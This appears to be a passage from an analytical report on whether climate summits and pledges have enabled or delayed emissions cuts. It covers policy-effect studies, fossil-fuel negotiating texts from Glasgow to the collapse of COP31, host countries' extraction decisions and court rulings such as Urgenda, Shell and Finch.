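The last figure is much smaller because Stechemesser and colleagues counted only 63 successes, each large and sudden enough to stand out. A building code that slowly improves the housing stock would not show up. Their approach gives stronger evidence of cause and effect but probably misses a good deal.

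The larger totals have the opposite weakness. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues count every policy equally, so an information campaign counts as much as a carbon tax. Their main model implies that each policy lowers emissions per unit of GDP by about 0.055%, or about 13% for the more than 245 policies China had by 2022. The six emerging economies, which include China, account for 1.8 of the 3.1 billion tonnes saved in 2022, so the total depends heavily on whether a policy in China has the same percentage effect as one in Estonia. Governments may also find it easier to pass climate laws where emissions are already falling. Both problems could make laws look more effective than they are.

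Stechemesser and colleagues found that combinations of policies usually worked better than single policies, with carbon taxes an exception. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) found that carbon pricing has not consistently cut power-sector emissions in developing countries, partly because prices there were too low.

Arvanitopoulos and colleagues tested whether policies did more in countries that also had a national target. In their model, 100 policies are associated with emissions about 14% lower relative to GDP in countries that promised an absolute cut from 1990 levels, the baseline Kyoto used. The figure is about 7% in countries with a relative target, such as a cut compared with business as usual. Policies in countries without a 1990 target had no detectable effect in this version of the model.

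This is what we would expect if the enabling claim is right, since a firm target gives ministries and investors reason to believe the policies will last. But most of the countries with 1990 targets are European, and their governments may simply have written stricter policies.

### The EU carbon market

The EU carbon market is the clearest case of a treaty commitment leading to a policy that researchers can evaluate well. The European Union launched it in 2005, largely to meet its Kyoto target. Power stations and factories need a permit for every tonne they emit and can trade permits with each other. Member states had blocked a proposed carbon tax in the 1990s, so Europe would plausibly have waited longer for a carbon price without Kyoto.

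Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, used data on emissions by sector to estimate what would have happened without the market. They found that it cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Permits were cheap for most of that period, but Bayer and Aklin point out that a low price can mean that firms are cutting emissions and need fewer permits.

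Studies of individual firms avoid many of the difficulties of comparing countries. The EU carbon market covers only plants above a certain size, so economists can compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones in the same country and industry. Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin and colleagues did this for French manufacturers in a 2024 paper and found that regulated firms cut their emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable fall in output or employment. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a cut of about 10% between 2005 and 2012 across four European countries.

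Colmer and colleagues also looked for leakage and found no sign that firms had outsourced their emissions. That conflicts with Aichele and Felbermayr's results, but the two studies measure different things. Regulated firms might keep making the same goods at home while consumers buy more imports. The EU also gave factories many of their permits free, which reduced the incentive to move.

### Whether summits lead to laws

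The estimates for national policy support the enabling claim only if international commitments caused the policies. Fankhauser, Caterina Gennaioli and Murray Collins tested this in 2016 with data on climate laws in 66 countries. Those countries had fewer than 40 such laws in 1997 and almost 500 by the end of 2013. They found that a country was much more likely to pass a climate law if others had passed similar ones. Kyoto increased legislation only in countries with formal obligations under it. Countries that hosted a climate summit tended to pass more laws afterwards, which the researchers attributed to the expectation that a host will show leadership.

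Kyoto's effect is evidence against the idea that binding international commitments make governments slower to legislate. But most countries joined Kyoto without a target, and joining did not lead them to pass more laws. In some ways, these countries were more like governments that sign voluntary declarations today. The influence of other countries' laws on a government's own legislation could support either side. If Kyoto led some governments to legislate and others copied them, the treaty also influenced countries outside it, but governments that copied policies that were working might have done so without any summit.

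The result for hosts is the most relevant to summits that produce only declarations, but it is also the easiest to doubt. Governments volunteer to host, and those already planning climate laws may be keener to do so.

### Paris and lending to polluting firms

The Paris Agreement is harder to evaluate than Kyoto because almost every country joined, leaving no group of non-members for comparison. Researchers have therefore looked at whether companies and banks behaved differently afterwards. If investors believed the pledges, lending to heavy emitters should have become scarcer or more expensive.

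Alessio Reghezza and colleagues matched bank loans to the borrowers' emissions and reported in 2022 that European banks had shifted credit away from polluting firms after the Paris Agreement. After Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, the same banks further reduced their lending to polluting American firms, relative to other borrowers. Worry about the cost of future regulation does not easily explain this further cut, since an American withdrawal made regulation there less likely. Pressure from European supervisors and shareholders may explain it better.

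Torsten Ehlers and colleagues, also in 2022, found that banks had charged carbon-intensive companies more for large loans since the Paris Agreement, but the premium was small compared with the risks those companies faced. The collapse in the oil price between mid-2014 and early 2016 complicates both studies, because it gave banks good reason to be wary of oil companies regardless of the agreement.

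Banks also made pledges. In 2024, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared European banks that had made voluntary net-zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks reduced lending to the sectors they had promised to target, but the other banks cut theirs by about as much. Firms that borrowed from the committed banks were no more likely to set climate targets. The committed banks did receive better environmental ratings. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which most of the big pledging banks had joined, closed in October 2025 after the largest American banks left.

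## What summit texts left out, and what host governments did

The European banks that made net-zero commitments named the industries they meant to lend less to, but governments were slower to name industries at climate summits. The 1992 convention mentions fossil fuels mainly in provisions meant to protect countries whose economies depend on selling them. The Paris Agreement does not mention them, and for years governments saw no conflict between joining it and opening new oil fields. Since then, vulnerable countries and campaigners have tried to get fossil fuels mentioned in summit texts, and producers have tried to prevent it.

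### From "phasedown" to no text

Delegates first named a fossil fuel in a COP text at Glasgow in 2021, according to edie, a British sustainability publication. The first draft called for "the phasing out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuel", the trade magazine Power Technology reported. By the end of the summit, "coal" had become "unabated coal power", meaning power stations that don't capture their CO2, and "subsidies" had become "inefficient" subsidies, a term nobody defined. In the closing session, India secured the best-known change, from "phase-out" of coal to "phasedown". The text covered oil and gas only through the line on subsidies.

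At the Dubai summit two years later, the presidency circulated a draft on 11 December listing actions countries could take, including reducing "both consumption and production of fossil fuels". The secretary-general of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, had already written to its members urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions. The version that governments adopted on 13 December omitted the word "production".

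That version is UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), in which governments call on one another to "contribute to" a list of "global efforts", including "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Each country contributes in a "nationally determined manner", so none has an amount or a date of its own. The one deadline, net zero by 2050, applies to the whole world. The phrase "in energy systems" excludes the oil and gas used to make plastics. The list also includes carbon capture, and in the next paragraph governments recognise a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers took to mean natural gas.

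Sultan al-Jaber, who presided over COP28, said that a COP agreement had language on fossil fuels "for the first time ever" (S&P Global, 2023). That is true of fossil fuels as a whole, though Glasgow had already named coal. IISD's *COP 28 heralds beginning of the end of fossil fuels* cites negotiation analysts who noted that some delegates had hoped for clear pathways to copy into their next national pledges, but were instead asked to contribute.

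At Belém in 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, championed a "roadmap" for carrying out the Dubai wording. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, one draft had three options for the roadmap, but later drafts had none because Saudi Arabia and Russia refused to accept it. TRT World's *EU rejects Brazil's COP30 draft* reported that 36 countries had threatened to reject any outcome without a plan to move away from fossil fuels, and that the EU's climate commissioner called the new draft "unacceptable". The EU then accepted a very similar text. Bardsley (2025) reported in *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment to phase out fossil fuels* that countries agreed to act "taking into account" decisions such as the UAE Consensus, the official name for the Dubai package. The Belém decision did not explain what that name referred to.

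A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the final draft again referred to Dubai only indirectly, according to the AFP report in Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The EU rejected it. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the bloc, said it would not endorse a text that didn't mention fossil fuels. Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize also objected, according to Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit*, and so did Britain. After 44 hours of overtime, the summit's Turkish president announced that there was no consensus. Hindustan Times' *No deal* notes that this was the first time since Copenhagen in 2009 that a COP had failed to adopt its cover decision.

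The Antalya draft was two texts, which the presidency called the Antalya Pact. Neither has any standing, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, although governments adopted separate decisions on subjects such as adaptation. Some press reports still treat the pact as the summit's result. One likely reason is that a target of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035 appeared both in the rejected draft and in a voluntary pledge that around 80 countries signed outside the negotiations, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Only the voluntary pledge still stands. The British government says in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *COP31 Outcomes* (2026) that whatever governments agreed before Antalya still holds. On that reading, the Dubai sentence remains governments' latest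 explicit agreement on fossil fuels.

### Why each producer has a veto

COPs decide by consensus because governments never agreed on a voting rule. In the 1990s they drafted one that would have allowed decisions by a large majority, but oil exporters objected and it never took effect. So one determined country can hold up a text that almost everyone else wants.

Suppose negotiators score drafts from 0 (no mention of fossil fuels) to 10 (a phase-out with dates). A large oil exporter will accept anything up to 2. A group of importers would be happy with 10 but will settle for 1. The final text then scores between 1 and 2, whatever the other 190 countries would like. If the importers refuse anything below 4, no draft is acceptable to everyone, and the summit ends without a text. Belém was roughly the first case and Antalya the second. Schmidt and Ockenfels expected the same problem with a common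 minimum.

The veto is a little weaker in practice. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the talks adopted a decision over Bolivia's objection. Overriding Saudi Arabia, Russia and their allies together would be much harder. What producers will accept also seems to change, since Saudi Arabia accepted the Dubai sentence. It may have helped that the same text endorsed carbon capture and transitional fuels, and that the summit's president ran another Gulf state's oil company.

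A deadlock favors producers over their critics. A producer loses little if there is no text, because every country then carries on as before. The EU and its allies gave up everything else in the pact, including its calls for action on methane and forests.

Some observers blame the EU for the collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU threatened to walk out. They also dispute the EU's claim that 130 countries backed a fossil-fuel roadmap, counting negotiating groups with more than 100 developing countries that did not. Both numbers can't be right if they describe the same demand, since fewer than 200 countries take part. But Hindustan Times uses 130 for countries that wanted to restate the Dubai wording,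 a smaller request than endorsing a roadmap. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries, and they rely on unnamed negotiators. Their account still helps to explain the resistance to the EU's demand. Many developing countries were already unhappy with how the pact dealt with finance and Europe's carbon border tax, and would not accept the fossil-fuel wording as well.

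After the COP31 talks in Antalya collapsed, there were calls to let governments vote. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, wanted "significant reform", according to IBTimes UK's *COP31 Climate Deal Fails*. The Antalya agenda already included an item on how the UN climate process makes decisions, but delegates could not reach consensus on it, so it passes automatically to the next summit. In Stiell (2026), *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, the UN's climate chief proposed more continuity between summits and a bigger advisory role for his secretariat. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that these plans would not drop consensus. Stiell was not in a position to promise that, because his office works for the governments that hold the vetoes.

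### Emissions count where the fuel burns

Even a strong pledge under the Paris Agreement can leave a producer's fossil-fuel exports untouched, because UN accounting rules have each country report the greenhouse gases released on its own territory. If a Japanese power station burns Australian coal, the CO2 goes into Japan's inventory. Australia reports only the emissions from mining the coal and moving it within the country.

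A hypothetical country exports gas that releases 90 million tonnes of CO2 a year when customers burn it. At home, it emits 10 million tonnes from power stations and 10 million from the machinery that processes and chills the gas. Its inventory counts only these 20 million tonnes. The country then runs that machinery on solar power and raises its gas exports by a third. Its reported emissions halve, so it can announce that it has met a 50% pledge, but the total including its customers' emissions has risen from 110 to 130 million tonnes.

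Under this system, importers count the emissions from the fuel they burn, so none are left out. If every importer had a strict pledge and kept it, exporters would run out of customers, and nobody would need to limit extraction separately. The production gap suggests that importers' pledges are too loose to have that effect.

Exporters also argue that if they stopped selling, someone else would supply the same customers. Economists who have studied oil markets think this is partly right. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2018 that each barrel the United States left undeveloped would lower world consumption by about half a barrel, because the smaller supply would raise the price and some buyers would use less.

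### Three hosts

A country that hosts a summit has more influence over its agenda than usual and gets more scrutiny. The United Arab Emirates hosted COP28, Brazil hosted COP30, and Australia led the negotiations at COP31 while Turkey provided the venue. The United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Australia all have large fossil-fuel industries.

| Host | Latest pledge for 2035 | Extraction decisions near the summit |
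|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (COP28, November–December 2023) | 47% below 2019 emissions | $17 billion of contracts for offshore gas (October 2023); new gas export plant (June 2024) |
| Brazil (COP30, November 2025) | 59–67% below 2005 emissions | 34 oil and gas blocks sold (June 2025); drilling licence near the Amazon's mouth (October 2025) |
| Australia (joint lead of COP31, November 2026) | 62–70% below 2005 emissions | Gas export project extended to 2070 (September 2025) |

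Al-Jaber was president of COP28 and chief executive of ADNOC, the Emirati national oil company. A year before the summit, ADNOC moved its target date for reaching a capacity of 5 million barrels of oil a day from 2030 to 2027. Eight weeks before the summit, it committed to the Hail and Ghasha gas fields, which it advertised as the first project of its kind that aimed to operate with net-zero emissions. That aim covered only the emissions from extracting the gas. The company planned to capture 1.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year there, while burning the fields' planned output of 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day would release around 30 million tonnes a year.

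Two days after the Dubai deal, the Guardian published an interview in which al-Jaber said ADNOC would keep investing in oil. He argued that the world would still need some oil, and that it should come from the producers with the lowest costs and emissions. This is compatible with the Dubai text, in which no country promised to produce less. Six months later ADNOC approved a plant at Ruwais that will export 9.6 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year, and the importing countries will report the emissions from burning it.

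Brazil's pledge depends mainly on stopping deforestation, which has long been one of the country's largest sources of emissions, so Brazil could meet it while producing more oil. In June 2025 the oil regulator auctioned exploration rights, and 19 of the 34 blocks it sold were in the Foz do Amazonas basin, off the northern coast. On 20 October, three weeks before delegates arrived in Belém, the environment agency Ibama licensed state-controlled Petrobras to drill an exploratory well in the same basin, about 500 kilometres from the river's mouth. Ibama had refused that licence in 2023. Lula defended the drilling by saying that oil money would help pay for the energy transition. Petrobras would need another licence to produce oil.

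During the summit, Lula called for a global roadmap away from fossil fuels. When it was dropped from the text, the Brazilian president of the talks said he would draw one up on his own responsibility, according to C2ES. The contradiction between the roadmap and Brazil's own drilling probably reflects disagreement about oil among its ministries. Many Brazilian campaigners saw it as hypocrisy, but a government that wanted only a cover for drilling would have had little reason to start a fight with Saudi Arabia over a roadmap.

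Australia's government gave the energy company Woodside final approval on 12 September 2025 to run its North West Shelf gas project until 2070, and announced its own 2035 climate pledge six days later. Customers abroad will burn most of the gas, and Australia's fossil-fuel exports already cause more than twice the emissions the country produces at home. The government had also approved seven coal projects in late 2024, mostly extensions of existing mines. At Belém, Australia joined a Colombian-led declaration in favour of moving away from fossil fuels, and its climate minister, Chris Bowen, said he would keep arguing for the transition. As president of the Antalya negotiations, he then oversaw a draft that left out fossil fuels, because a president has to seek wording that everyone will accept.

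These three cases can't show that hosting a summit gives governments political cover for extraction, because nobody knows what each government would have approved without the summit. Licensing takes years, and oil companies had wanted to drill off the Amazon for more than a decade. Australia approved the North West Shelf extension before it knew it would lead the talks, although it had been campaigning to host them.

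A list of hosts chosen because they produce a lot of oil, gas or coal will probably show a lot of extraction. Other hosts restricted it. France hosted the Paris summit in 2015 and two years later passed a law that ended new exploration licences and set 2040 as the end date for production. Denmark, which hosted the Copenhagen summit, stopped offering new North Sea licences in 2020. France produced only about 1% of the oil it used, so its law gave up little production. Together, the cases suggest that the size of a host's fossil-fuel industry predicts its decisions better than the summit does, which is closest to the no-effect claim. They do establish that a government can make climate pledges and expand fossil-fuel production in the same month without breaching the texts it signed.

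### Promised technologies

The Hail and Ghasha project shows how a promised technology can make expansion look compatible with a climate goal. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, then at Lancaster University, argued in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) that the same has happened across climate policy. They matched each framing of the climate goal in the history of the UN talks with the technologies experts expected to achieve it at the time.

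At Rio in 1992, governments talked of stabilising emissions, and hopes rested on energy efficiency, forests and nuclear power. Around the time of Kyoto, the goal became a percentage cut, and carbon capture joined the list. By Copenhagen, negotiators were discussing concentrations of CO2 in the air, and modellers were combining carbon capture with power stations that burn plants and wood. After Paris, the goal was a temperature limit, and the models relied on removing CO2 from the air on a huge scale. In McLaren and Markusson's account, each new promise made it seem safe to put off cuts. When the technology arrived late or not at all, governments reformulated the goal and a new promise replaced the old one.

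The models themselves can produce this delay. Many calculate the cheapest route to a target and discount future costs, often by about 5% a year. At that rate, removing a tonne of CO2 for $200 in fifty years counts as a cost of about $17 today. Almost any cut a government could make now looks expensive by comparison, so the model postpones cuts and removes the CO2 later, which is sensible only if the removal happens.

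The rejected Antalya draft fits the pattern. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, it had no mention of moving away from fossil fuels but included an ambition to raise carbon capture to gigatonne levels by 2035. Existing plants worldwide can capture roughly 50 to 65 million tonnes a year, so capacity would have to grow at least fifteenfold in nine years. Much of the CO2 they capture goes into oil fields, where companies use it to push out more oil. The EU complained that the draft gave the impression that carbon capture could replace emissions cuts.

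McLaren and Markusson offer the best-developed mechanism for the delay claim, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. But their account is an interpretation of history. They can show that promises and postponement went together, but it is much harder to show that governments would have cut more without the promises, since they might have chosen a weaker goal instead. Some promises also came true, and solar power did better than its supporters expected.

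Oil companies also made climate pledges. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies wrote with what they did between 2009 and 2020. They counted climate-related words in annual reports, sorted the companies' strategies into pledges and concrete actions, and examined production and spending. BP and Shell in particular wrote much more about climate and the energy transition over time. Their strategies consisted mostly of pledges. From 2010 to 2018, low-carbon energy took about 2.3% of BP's capital spending, 1.3% of Shell's, and 0.2% of both Chevron's and ExxonMobil's. Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing appeared well founded.

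The study's data end in 2020, the year BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, which looked like the start of a change. BP weakened that target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The study doesn't measure whether the companies' claims persuaded any government to hold off regulating them, which the argument about delay depends on. It also leaves out state-owned companies such as ADNOC, which produce more than half of the world's oil and answer to the same governments that sign the summit texts.

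### What it cost the United States to leave

The Paris Agreement is fairly easy to leave, which suggests that its pledges don't constrain governments much. After three years as a member, a party can withdraw with one year's notice. Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but these rules delayed it until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden brought the country back 107 days later. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States out of the 1992 UN climate convention, in which it had remained during his first term.

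No government imposed a tariff or a fine on the United States for leaving. The United States lost its say in decisions under the agreement, but it saved money by cancelling about $4 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. No other country has left. The British government counts 193 countries and the European Union as still committed, and together they produce around 85% of global emissions. That is some evidence for Harstad's view that shallow pledges keep countries in, though a country that can stay in without doing much has no reason to leave.

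Washington has since threatened countries that want binding rules. In October 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, were due to adopt a mandatory price on ships' emissions. The Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Barrett credited trade penalties with holding the Montreal Protocol together, but here a large country used the threat of them against an agreement. This complicates the argument that voluntary pledges crowded out binding limits, because in the one sector where governments came close to a binding global price, the obstacle was US threats, not complacency about pledges.

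### The Dubai words as a standard

Defenders of the summits reply that the Dubai sentence gave opponents of expansion something to quote, even though it was never going to close an oil field by itself. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited it within hours of the collapse at Antalya, reminding governments that they had already agreed to move away from fossil fuels and now had to speed up and pay for it, according to allAfrica. The European Council had made the Dubai commitment part of the EU's negotiating position in October. Judges have also started to use summit texts.

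The producers' behaviour partly supports this reply. Saudi Arabia and Russia would not have resisted a phrase for two summits if they thought it was worthless. Russia's delegate at Antalya said cutting supply faster than demand would bring shortages and price shocks, which only makes sense if he thought the words could influence supply. He may have been more worried about investors than about governments.

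It is harder to find a licence that a government refused because of the Dubai summit. Britain has stopped issuing licences for new oil and gas fields, but the Labour Party promised to do this in 2023, months before the summit. The standard has mostly changed what governments argue about. In 2021 they argued over coal, and by 2026 several of them preferred no agreement to one that left out oil and gas. This is the kind of change the enabling claim predicts, though so far it has happened only in words.

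Some governments have taken the subject outside the UN talks. After the roadmap was dropped from the Belém text, Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference on moving away from fossil fuels in the Colombian port of Santa Marta in April 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as the first of an annual series. At Antalya, the EU cited the Santa Marta process as evidence of momentum. Because only willing states take part, Saudi Arabia and Russia cannot veto what it produces, but they are also under no pressure to follow its recommendations.

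How much such a group can achieve depends on who joins. If a few producers leave oil in the ground, the price rises and others pump more. If a few importers burn less, the price falls and others buy more. A group with both kinds of member can offset some of this, because the two effects on the price partly cancel out. The hosts are on different sides of the coal trade. Colombia is a major exporter, and much of Europe's imported coal arrives through a port in the Netherlands. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, had also stopped granting new licences for oil and gas exploration when he took office in 2022. His term ended in August 2026, and his successor can resume licensing just as easily.

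## How courts turned voluntary pledges into legal duties

Judges in several countries have ordered governments to do more about climate change. Some of the judges took their standard from summit texts that governments had adopted believing they were not binding. A government that loses a final court case has to comply or openly defy the judges, whereas a new president can reverse a licensing policy with a signature. These rulings are the strongest evidence for the enabling claim, but their weight depends on how the losing governments responded.

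### How a Dutch target became binding

After 2011 the Dutch government lowered its target for 2020 from a 30% cut in emissions, compared with 1990, to its share of a 20% cut across the European Union. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, asked the courts to order a cut of 40%, or at least 25%. In 2015 the District Court in The Hague ordered a 25% cut, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands made it final in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), a year before the deadline.

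The District Court held that Urgenda could not rely on the climate treaties themselves, so it found a legal duty in the Dutch law of negligence, partly by applying a test from a 1965 case about a cellar hatch left open in a café. Under that test, a court considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and how hard it would be to take precautions. The higher courts relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to its residents must take suitable measures against it, and the Supreme Court held that this duty covers dangers decades away.

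The government also argued that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter. The judges replied that any country could use that argument to escape its responsibility, so each must do "its part" whatever the others do. In effect, they denied the Netherlands this excuse without waiting for a treaty.

The size of the Dutch share of the cuts was harder to determine. The Supreme Court accepted that this is normally a question for politicians, and that the cuts governments agree on at COPs are not legally binding in themselves. But judges interpreting the Convention may look for common ground among states, and a non-binding text can be evidence of it if it expresses a very widely supported view. The court added that judges should use this method only in clear-cut cases.

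The common ground in this case was a range for rich countries' emissions in 2020, 25–40% below their 1990 level. The range came from a scenario for keeping warming to 2°C, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published in 2007. Delegates at the Bali COP cited that part of the IPCC's report the same year. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol recognised the range in a resolution and urged rich countries to raise their targets towards it, and delegates at Doha repeated the call in 2012. None of these texts obliged the Netherlands to cut its emissions.

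The government's statements counted against it too. In 2009 its environment minister had told parliament that a cut of 25–40% was necessary to keep the 2°C goal within reach. In court, the government said it could do less by 2020 and speed up afterwards, reaching 49% by 2030. It conceded that cutting emissions at an even pace to reach 49% would mean a cut of about 28% by 2020, and it never explained why a later start was responsible. The judges ordered a 25% cut, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the government. This held the Netherlands to a non-binding figure that was higher than its binding EU target.

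The summit texts seem to have mattered, because the Supreme Court relied on the agreement among states to justify setting a figure that Dutch politicians had rejected. A court might still have adopted the range without any summit, since it came from scientists. The Cancún resolution also came out of talks under the Kyoto Protocol, which was a binding treaty, so the case doesn't show what voluntary declarations could achieve alone.

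### What the Dutch government did

The government closed the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, several years ahead of schedule. In April 2020 it announced a wider package to comply with the ruling, with at least half of the expected emissions cuts coming from limits on coal plants. But Legal Planet's *The Netherlands Will Likely Meet Ambitious Climate Targets* (2020) pointed out that most of the effect would come after 2020. Later that year, PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Climate and Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) projected that the country would reach 25% only if the pandemic hit the economy hard, the winter was mild and power stations produced relatively little.

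Emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below 1990 levels. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda target* (2022), the order capped them at 165.4 million tonnes a year, so the government met the target by only about 1 million tonnes. Road transport emissions fell by 15% that year, or roughly 4 million tonnes, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022). Without the pandemic, the government would almost certainly have missed the target. It might also have missed it if the Hemweg coal plant had stayed open, since a plant of that size can emit around 3 million tonnes a year. Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, attributed the result to coincidence, "Not because of policy", in NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*.

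The cap also applies to later years. The Netherlands narrowly broke it in 2021, with emissions 24.9% below 1990, and met it in 2022 mainly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive, according to NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023). That year the government also let coal plants run more to save gas. The order probably led to one plant closing early and kept coal on the political agenda, but energy prices and the pandemic had more effect on whether the country complied.

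### Germany and Switzerland

A March 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in one respect, leading parliament to rewrite a target. A 2019 law had set yearly emissions limits up to 2030, when emissions were to be 55% below 1990 levels, but it specified little for the years after. The law also included the Paris temperature goal, which the judges treated as parliament's own definition of its constitutional duty to protect the climate. They relied on an expert estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards, and concluded that the limits up to 2030 would use up almost all of it. Younger people would then face cuts so drastic that they would restrict nearly every freedom.

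The court ordered parliament to say how emissions would fall after 2030, but it did not find the 55% target too weak. Within about three months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. An election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls. The EU had also just raised its own target, so Germany would have had to do more anyway. In 2024 a later government relaxed the rules that forced individual ministries to act when they missed their yearly limits.

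In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk. The judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. They held that a state must set a carbon budget or something equivalent, adopt interim targets and show that it is meeting them, but they did not specify how large the emissions cuts must be. The evidence against Switzerland included its lack of such a budget and its failure to meet its own target of a 20% cut by 2020.

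The Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough. The ruling has had more effect in the Netherlands. In January 2026 a court in The Hague applied it to Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and gave the state eighteen months to put absolute emissions targets into law. The judges used the climate convention and the Paris Agreement to assess whether the state had done enough, according to Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*. The government has announced an appeal.

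### Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, took the same approach against the oil company Shell. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its products, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The judges based the order on Dutch negligence law, which they interpreted using the Paris goals, UN guidelines on business and human rights, and the IPCC's pathways for 1.5°C.

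An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage that any one company should cut, as Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* reports. The judges also reasoned that Shell could comply by stopping its resale of other companies' fuel, which competitors would then sell to the same customers. Shell had already announced a 50% cut in emissions from its own operations, so the judges saw no threatened breach to prevent there. That voluntary pledge helped the company avoid a binding order on those emissions, which is some of the most direct evidence for the delay claim.

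Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held its hearing in May 2026. Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. In May 2026, Germany's highest civil court took a position close to Shell's when it rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Milieudefensie has also filed a second suit over Shell's plans for new oil and gas fields.

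### British oil and gas fields after Finch

UN accounting leaves emissions from burning exported fuel out of the producing country's total, and British planning authorities used to treat extraction projects in much the same way. Sarah Finch, a campaigner in Surrey, challenged the county council's permission for oil wells at Horse Hill because the environmental assessment ignored the CO2 from burning the oil. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour by three votes to two. The majority held that the assessment had to include those emissions because extracting the oil would inevitably lead to its being burned.

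Three months later, the High Court quashed the permission for a new coal mine in Cumbria. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session ruled that the consents for two North Sea fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, were unlawful for the same reason. Ministers had approved Jackdaw in June 2022 and Rosebank in September 2023 (Hamid 2026, *Jackdaw and Rosebank*). Hamid wrote for Greenpeace, which brought the challenge with another group. The judge let the companies go on building, but they could not extract anything without a new consent.

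Energy secretary Miatta Fahnbulleh gave Jackdaw its new consent in October 2026, and gas was flowing the next month. She said the project would improve energy security and was compatible with Britain's climate commitments. Quinn's *Labour set to reject Rosebank oil field after approving gas drilling* reported that she was expected to refuse Rosebank, whose oil would cause about seven times Jackdaw's emissions. By early December she had not decided, and LBC's *Decision on Rosebank oil field expected to be delayed until 2027* reported that nearly 100 Labour backbenchers had urged the prime minister to reject the field.

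Finch delayed two fields, one of which is now producing. The ruling rests on environmental assessment law, so officials had to count the emissions but could still approve the project afterwards. If Fahnbulleh refuses Rosebank on climate grounds, it will be a rare example of a government rejecting a major oil field for that reason.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025, for which Vanuatu and a group of Pacific law students had campaigned, limited governments' discretion over the size of their Paris pledges. The Paris Agreement says that each government's new pledge "will" go further than its last, and the opinion largely settles whether that word creates a duty. Daily Maverick's *ICJ ruling a game changer that can potentially turbocharge climate action* (2025) quotes the judges describing an obligation to maintain "successive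 and progressive" pledges. Under the opinion, governments must also take measures capable of achieving what they pledged.

The judges went beyond the summit texts on fossil fuels. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* records their view that a state may be committing an internationally wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including through fossil-fuel production, consumption, exploration licences and subsidies. The judges did not declare every new licence unlawful, but IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* advises producing countries to stop issuing licences and development consents if they want to avoid legal risk. Since the duty is one of conduct, a government could try to defend a new field by pointing to the rest of its climate policy.

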